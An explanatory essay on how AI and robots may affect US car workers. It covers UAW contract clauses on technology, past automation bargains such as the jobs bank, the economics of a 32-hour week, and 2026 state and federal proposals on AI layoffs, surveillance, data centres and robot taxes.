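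AI could also narrow some gaps in pay. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Barr describes an experiment in which professionals wrote short reports with and without AI. AI cut the time they took by 40% and improved quality by 18%, and those who had done worst without it gained the most. If employers paid for that improvement, less skilled workers would catch up. Employers might also decide they no longer need to pay extra for skilled workers.

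If the gains go to owners, few workers will receive much of them through their savings. The wealthiest tenth of American households hold nearly three-quarters of all wealth, according to the survey Barr cited in November, and the bottom half hold about 2%.

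## The safeguards unions want in contracts and in law

In April, Fain asked for a right to negotiate how AI affects his members' jobs. Members at the Detroit Three already have part of that right. The companies tell the union about new machinery and discuss it, but the union can't stop them from buying it. For most of its history, the UAW accepted automation and bargained over what its members would get in return.

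### What the current contracts say about new technology

The national agreement that the UAW and General Motors (2023) signed after the strike has a "Rights of Corporation" paragraph, which for decades has left the choice of products, plant locations and manufacturing methods to the company. GM therefore doesn't need the union's consent to install a robot. Other clauses deal with the consequences of such choices, with rules on notice before layoffs, subcontracting, and the transfer of major operations between plants.

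Workers can also file grievances over production standards, which set how much work the company may demand in a given time. This may be the most useful clause in the contract for someone whose job has been sped up by a new machine. Production standards are one of the few issues over which the UAW has traditionally been able to strike before a contract expires.

The UAW's (2023) contents list for its Ford agreement includes a letter headed "New Technology" in the supplement for skilled trades such as electricians and toolmakers. Since the 1980s, UAW agreements have generally promised advance notice of new equipment and discussion in a joint committee. They have also given members some protection against losing work to people outside the union when the tools change.

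Suppose a robot replaces ten welders and needs two people to program and repair it. The union loses eight jobs if its electricians get that work, and all ten if salaried engineers or the robot maker's technicians do. A clause reserving the work for union electricians helps the skilled trades but does nothing for the ten welders.

At Ford, "sharing of information on the future of work" is a regular item at meetings of the joint national committee, and joint local committees review how many workers future products and plants will need, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2023). The local committees must keep what they learn confidential, which the site takes as proof that union leaders hide job cuts from members. Ford probably wouldn't share unreleased plans without confidentiality, but it also prevents members from organising against machines they haven't heard about.

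One clause limits how a company may use technology it already has. The UAW won a promise for its salaried members at Ford that the company will not use cameras to set production standards or to monitor them in order to start disciplinary action (UAW, 2023). AI makes this more important, because software can now time every movement a camera records. A similar promise for assembly workers would address Fain's fear that the worker will become an adjunct to the tool.

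The 2023 contracts also gave the union the right to strike over plant closures, but that right would not help if a company kept a plant open and gradually replaced most of its workers.

### What earlier contracts gave workers in return for automation

In 1948 GM offered the UAW an "annual improvement factor", a yearly raise meant to reflect rising productivity, on top of an adjustment for the cost of living. The productivity raise began at three cents an hour, about 2% of pay. The five-year contract of 1950, known as the Treaty of Detroit, increased it to four cents and stated that producing more "with the same amount of human effort" was a sound objective. A real raise of 2% a year compounds to about 22% over ten years.

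This was close to what Fain now wants when he says wages should rise with productivity. In return, the union largely stopped asking for a say in GM's prices and investments. The bargain also helped only people who kept their jobs, and the union gave up the raises in 1982, when the carmakers were losing money and laying off workers.

The UAW won layoff pay in 1955. Its president, Walter Reuther, had demanded a guaranteed annual wage, and Ford agreed to something smaller. The company paid five cents into a fund for every hour worked, and the fund topped up a laid-off worker's state unemployment benefit. Together the payments came to 65% of take-home pay for four weeks and 60% for up to 22 more. Later contracts raised the level to about 95%. The Detroit contracts still include a plan of this kind, but it suits temporary layoffs better than permanent ones. The funds at GM and Chrysler ran out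 of money in the 1975 recession.

The jobs bank of 1984 dealt with automation most directly. GM agreed to keep paying workers with at least a year's service if new technology, outsourcing or a productivity deal eliminated their jobs. These workers trained, filled in for absent colleagues or did community work until the company had a vacancy. GM limited its commitment to $1 billion over six years. At first the programme did not cover workers laid off because sales had fallen, but in 1990 the union won protection against long layoffs of that kind too.

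The jobs bank gave GM a reason to automate slowly. If robots replaced 400 workers and GM still had to pay all 400, it would save money only as they retired or quit. If 6% left each year and there were no vacancies for the rest, GM would still be paying more than half of them after ten years.

The programme depended on the company finding other work for people, but the Detroit companies kept losing customers and closing plants. By 2005 about 12,000 people were in jobs banks, including workers at GM's former parts division, Delphi. Critics treated the banks as proof that the union had ruined the industry. When GM and Chrysler needed federal loans in December 2008, the Bush administration made ending the jobs bank one of its terms. The union had already agreed to suspend it, and it closed at both companies early in 2009.

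A new jobs bank limited to workers displaced by AI and robots might avoid some of this trouble, though the union and company would have to agree on why each job had disappeared. The bank would still depend on the company's ability to pay for it.

### Thirty-two hours' work for forty hours' pay

A worker on $40 an hour earns $1,600 in a 40-hour week. If the company pays the same for 32 hours, each hour costs $50, or 25% more. The hourly cost of health insurance and other benefits also rises by 25%, because the company provides them to each worker regardless of hours worked.

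Whether a company could afford this depends on how much labour its new machines save. The imaginary plant in the carmakers' case had 3,000 workers on a 40-hour week, for a total of 120,000 hours. It bought robots that cut the labour in each car by a fifth, so the same output now takes 96,000 hours. The company can cut 600 jobs and keep the 40-hour week, or keep all 3,000 workers on 32 hours at the same weekly pay. With the shorter week, its wage bill stays the same and the workers get the whole gain as free time.

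The company would then gain nothing from the robots, so it would have no reason to buy more. A 36-hour week at full pay would split the gain between the company and its workers. The plant would need about 2,670 workers, which would save 270 of the 600 jobs and still cut the wage bill by 11%. Without robots, a 32-hour week would require 750 more workers and raise the wage bill by a quarter, which is why carmakers found the idea absurd.

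Fain demanded a 32-hour week in 2023. The companies refused, and the final contracts kept the 40-hour week, though they added two weeks of paid parental leave. In 2024 Sanders introduced a bill to lower the threshold for overtime pay from 40 hours to 32 over four years, and Fain testified for it. A law would apply to the non-union plants in the South as well as to Detroit, but not to plants abroad.

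The union has tried before to shorten the work week in stages. In 1976 a strike at Ford won extra paid days off, which union leaders hoped would lead to a four-day week. The union gave up those days in the 1982 concessions that also ended the productivity raises.

In April 2026, Haglund reported, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that companies should cut the working week to 32 hours without cutting pay, to reward workers for productivity gains from AI. The proposal was part of a 13-page blueprint for policymakers. Altman's support makes the demand harder to dismiss, although OpenAI would not bear the cost of a shorter week in car plants.

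The Miami Herald noted that Fain set out no bargaining demands on AI in June, so it isn't clear whether he would accept 36 hours, revive the jobs bank or ask for a veto over particular machines. The next major talks are not until 2028, but the companies are now choosing equipment that they will still be using then.

### From bargaining to legislation

Contracts cover only union members, and non-union plants produce most of the cars built in the United States, so the AFL-CIO also wants laws. Its Workers First Initiative on AI, launched in autumn 2025, includes principles for employers and legislators and a state-level campaign. The leaders of the AFL-CIO's Massachusetts and California federations chair the task force that runs that campaign.

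Much of this agenda concerns employers' use of AI to manage workers. Shuler wants to limit surveillance, prevent discrimination by algorithms and give workers a say before employers introduce a system. In an AFL-CIO survey of more than 1,200 workers, 95% said a human should make decisions about hiring, firing and pay, according to Broadband Breakfast. 94% wanted to know if AI was monitoring them, but only 7% said their employer had told them that it was. Fain fears surveillance too, but he is more worried about machines replacing his members, and fewer of the proposed laws deal with replacement.

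| Measure | What it would do for a car assembly worker | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of AI firing decisions | Prevent some unfair dismissals, but not job cuts | Signed into law in California |
| Layoff notices that mention AI | Give the reason for a layoff | New York, Connecticut, and California from July 2027 |
| Federal reports on AI and jobs | Give the union better information | Bills in both houses of Congress |
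| Data-centre moratorium | Possibly delay better robots | Bills in both houses |
| Robot tax | Slow automation if the tax is high enough | Proposal |
| Ban on replacing truck drivers | Nothing inside the plant | Teamsters' demand |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Replace some income when unemployment is very high | Senate bill |

### Laws on notice and dismissal

California has gone furthest. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to stop AI from firing workers without human oversight, according to the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*. On 30 September 2026 he signed a new version and three other workplace laws. Employers may no longer rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely mainly on one, a person must support the decision with other relevant information, according to Xinhua's *California governor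 signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Two of the other laws restrict surveillance, including software that infers workers' emotions.

The fourth law deals with replacing workers. Employers already have to give notice before a mass layoff, and from July 2027 they will also have to say whether AI or other automation wholly or substantially caused it. The state will publish a summary every quarter. The law does not change the 60-day notice period, the penalties or the size of layoff covered, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, an analysis by a law firm that represents employers. A company can therefore replace workers with automation as long as it discloses the reason and gives the required notice. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the law, along with the one on dismissals, because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

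California's law will cover Tesla's non-union plant in Fremont, where the company is building its Optimus robots, but not the UAW's members in Michigan. It also covers only layoffs. The German research on robots found that factories mostly shrank by hiring fewer young people, which no notice law of this kind would require employers to report.

New York's experience suggests that employers may also fail to disclose AI's role in layoffs when asked. Since 2025 the state has asked employers to say on layoff notices whether AI was a reason. None said it was in the first year, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Yet the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts nationwide in the first 11 months of 2026 for which employers cited AI, or 21% of all cuts. The two counts cover different places and different kinds of announcement.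 Companies may also want to mention AI to investors, who value efficiency, but leave it off a government form. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is clear guidance on what counts.

A federal bill from senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would collect more data. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make companies report AI's effects on jobs to the Labor Department, which would publish quarterly figures on layoffs, hiring and retraining. The hiring figures might reveal a slow decline in jobs that layoff notices miss, and the UAW could use them in bargaining. But experts cited in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) think the biggest change may be in the tasks people do at work, which is harder to measure than the number of jobs.

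Some laws forbid replacement outright. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) reports that in September the state barred its state university system from replacing faculty with AI and required public school employees to be human. A state can make such rules for its own schools fairly easily, because it runs them and no competitor can take their work by using robots. A carmaker under the same rule would have to compete with companies that were still free to replace their workers.

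### The data-centre moratorium

The bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March would halt the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (quoted in Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). The bill's effect would depend heavily on who decided whether a later law met that standard. A weak law might end the moratorium, but if Congress could not agree on any law, the moratorium would continue indefinitely.

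A data centre moratorium would protect car workers only indirectly, if at all. The cobots at Factory ZERO are already installed, and existing data centres would keep running. A moratorium might slow the training of models that let robots handle unfamiliar parts, and it could raise the price of computing for projects like the one Stellantis plans with Microsoft. But companies could train models abroad, and the robots' main difficulties in 2026 included hands that broke, a hardware problem that more computing would not fix. Office workers would probably benefit sooner, since their employers need large amounts of computing to replace them.

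The moratorium makes more sense as a way to put pressure on the industry. AI companies want to build quickly, so they would have a reason to stop lobbying against safeguards if they couldn't build until Congress passed them. Any benefit to car workers would then depend on how the safeguards applied to factories.

Data centres are unpopular enough to make this a serious political idea. In the November midterms, voters approved 46 of 47 measures to restrict them, and Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed having one built in their area (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Hawley also called for a moratorium that month. But much of the opposition comes from people worried about electricity bills, water and noise. Matt Hasan, an economist, distinguished a coalition "demanding accountability" from one prepared to stop construction across the country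 when he spoke to Newsweek (*Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). Developers could satisfy many of those opponents by paying for their own power, but that would not save any jobs in car plants.

### Robot taxes, human drivers and benefits

A robot tax could affect a car plant directly. In the invented town, robots that cost $10 million a year replaced 400 workers who had earned $24 million, so the company saved $14 million a year. To make that automation unprofitable, the tax would have to exceed $14 million a year, or $35,000 for each job replaced. If the tax only matched the employer's share of the main payroll taxes on the workers' wages, which is 7.65%, the company would pay about $1.8 million a year, or about $4,600 for each lost job, and would still automate.

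A tax at the lower rate is therefore a way to raise money for displaced workers, while a tax high enough to stop automation would leave American plants with higher costs than foreign ones. Either tax would need a definition of a robot. A cobot (a robot that works alongside people) that does half of one person's job is difficult to tax fairly, and so is a truck redesigned to have fewer parts to assemble.

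Robot tax proposals differ in whom they would tax. Sanders would tax large companies that replace workers, which would include carmakers. OpenAI also supports a robot tax, which Haglund describes as a way to shift more of the burden to AI companies. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would use industry money for job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. Weingarten and Teamsters president Sean O'Brien endorsed it in statements that Kelly's office published with *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

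The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, want Congress to bar self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers. Hawley endorsed this at the union's convention in June, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda*. Such a ban would be the strongest kind of job protection, because it would preserve the job even if a machine could do it. Supporters of the technology say it will make roads safer and help an industry short of drivers.

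A similar rule for assembly lines would work less well. A load going from Detroit to Chicago has to travel on American roads, so every trucking company would face the same rule. Cars can be imported from Mexico or South Korea, so a minimum number of workers per line would make American cars more expensive than imports unless tariffs made up the difference. Fain supports tariffs, so he could consistently support both, though car buyers would pay higher prices.

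In October, Senate Democrats led by Ron Wyden proposed extending unemployment benefits from the usual maximum of 26 weeks to as many as 52 once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. The bill would also set minimum standards for benefits and cover more kinds of worker. Because the extension would depend on the unemployment rate, officials would not have to work out what caused each layoff, which Trade Adjustment Assistance required. But an assembler whose plant automated while the rest of the economy was doing well would get no extra weeks.

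### Where the unions disagree

The moratorium divides unions by what their members do. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that National Nurses United, the flight attendants' union and the American Association of University Professors support it. The building trades oppose it because their members earn good wages building data centres. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, and other leaders at the AFL-CIO's June convention also rejected it. Lynch told Axios that hospitals and universities will need the data centres and that "we can build data centers responsibly".

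The convention passed a resolution demanding that politicians choose between Big Tech and working people. It passed easily, perhaps because builders and nurses can both support its call for "responsible and careful technological change".

Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests a way to bring the two sides together. It argues that because the public dislikes data centres, the unions that build them are in a good position to demand that AI companies protect jobs and share their profits. This resembles Fain's dream of striking Ford over a dispute at a university. But electricians would have to risk their current work to protect other people's future jobs.

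Arria reports that union leaders who embrace AI have met opposition from their own rank-and-file members. Leaders who work with the industry may get some influence over the technology, but members can reasonably ask whether the companies are using the union's name to make their products acceptable.

The Teamsters have also shown that a union can find support in both parties. Hawley's Faster Labor Contracts Act, which would stop employers from dragging out talks with newly formed unions, passed the House in June. It could matter more to car workers than some bills about AI, because workers at a non-union plant can't bargain over robots until they have a union and a first contract.

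### The position in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these AI bills by early December. The states had done more, but mostly on surveillance, dismissal and disclosure. Connecticut's law, in force since October, requires companies to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring and to say whether layoffs are connected to AI. In August, New York legislators and unions urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign a bill that would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

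The Trump administration has mostly left AI companies alone and has pushed for more data centres. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* that, at about the time Newsom signed California's laws, Trump met AI executives at the White House and announced that they had made a "morally binding" agreement on safety. Such an agreement can't be enforced in court. Trump does accept some rules, and said he would have signed a Republican bill to make technology companies pay for the power their data centres need.

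The administration has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested each such move since then and argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

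Congress can override state laws, and in June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft covers state laws on developing AI (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*). California's new workplace laws regulate how employers use AI, so the bill might not override them, though companies could dispute in court where development ends and use begins.

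Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 1 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and called for a pause on advanced AI. Gioino (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that he will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Bills on reporting or electricity costs have Republican supporters, so they have a better chance than a moratorium.

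If the federal government overrode state AI laws, protections in union contracts would survive, because private-sector bargaining rests on federal labour law. A clause the UAW won at the Detroit Three in 2028 would probably be harder for the federal government to undo than a law passed in Michigan.
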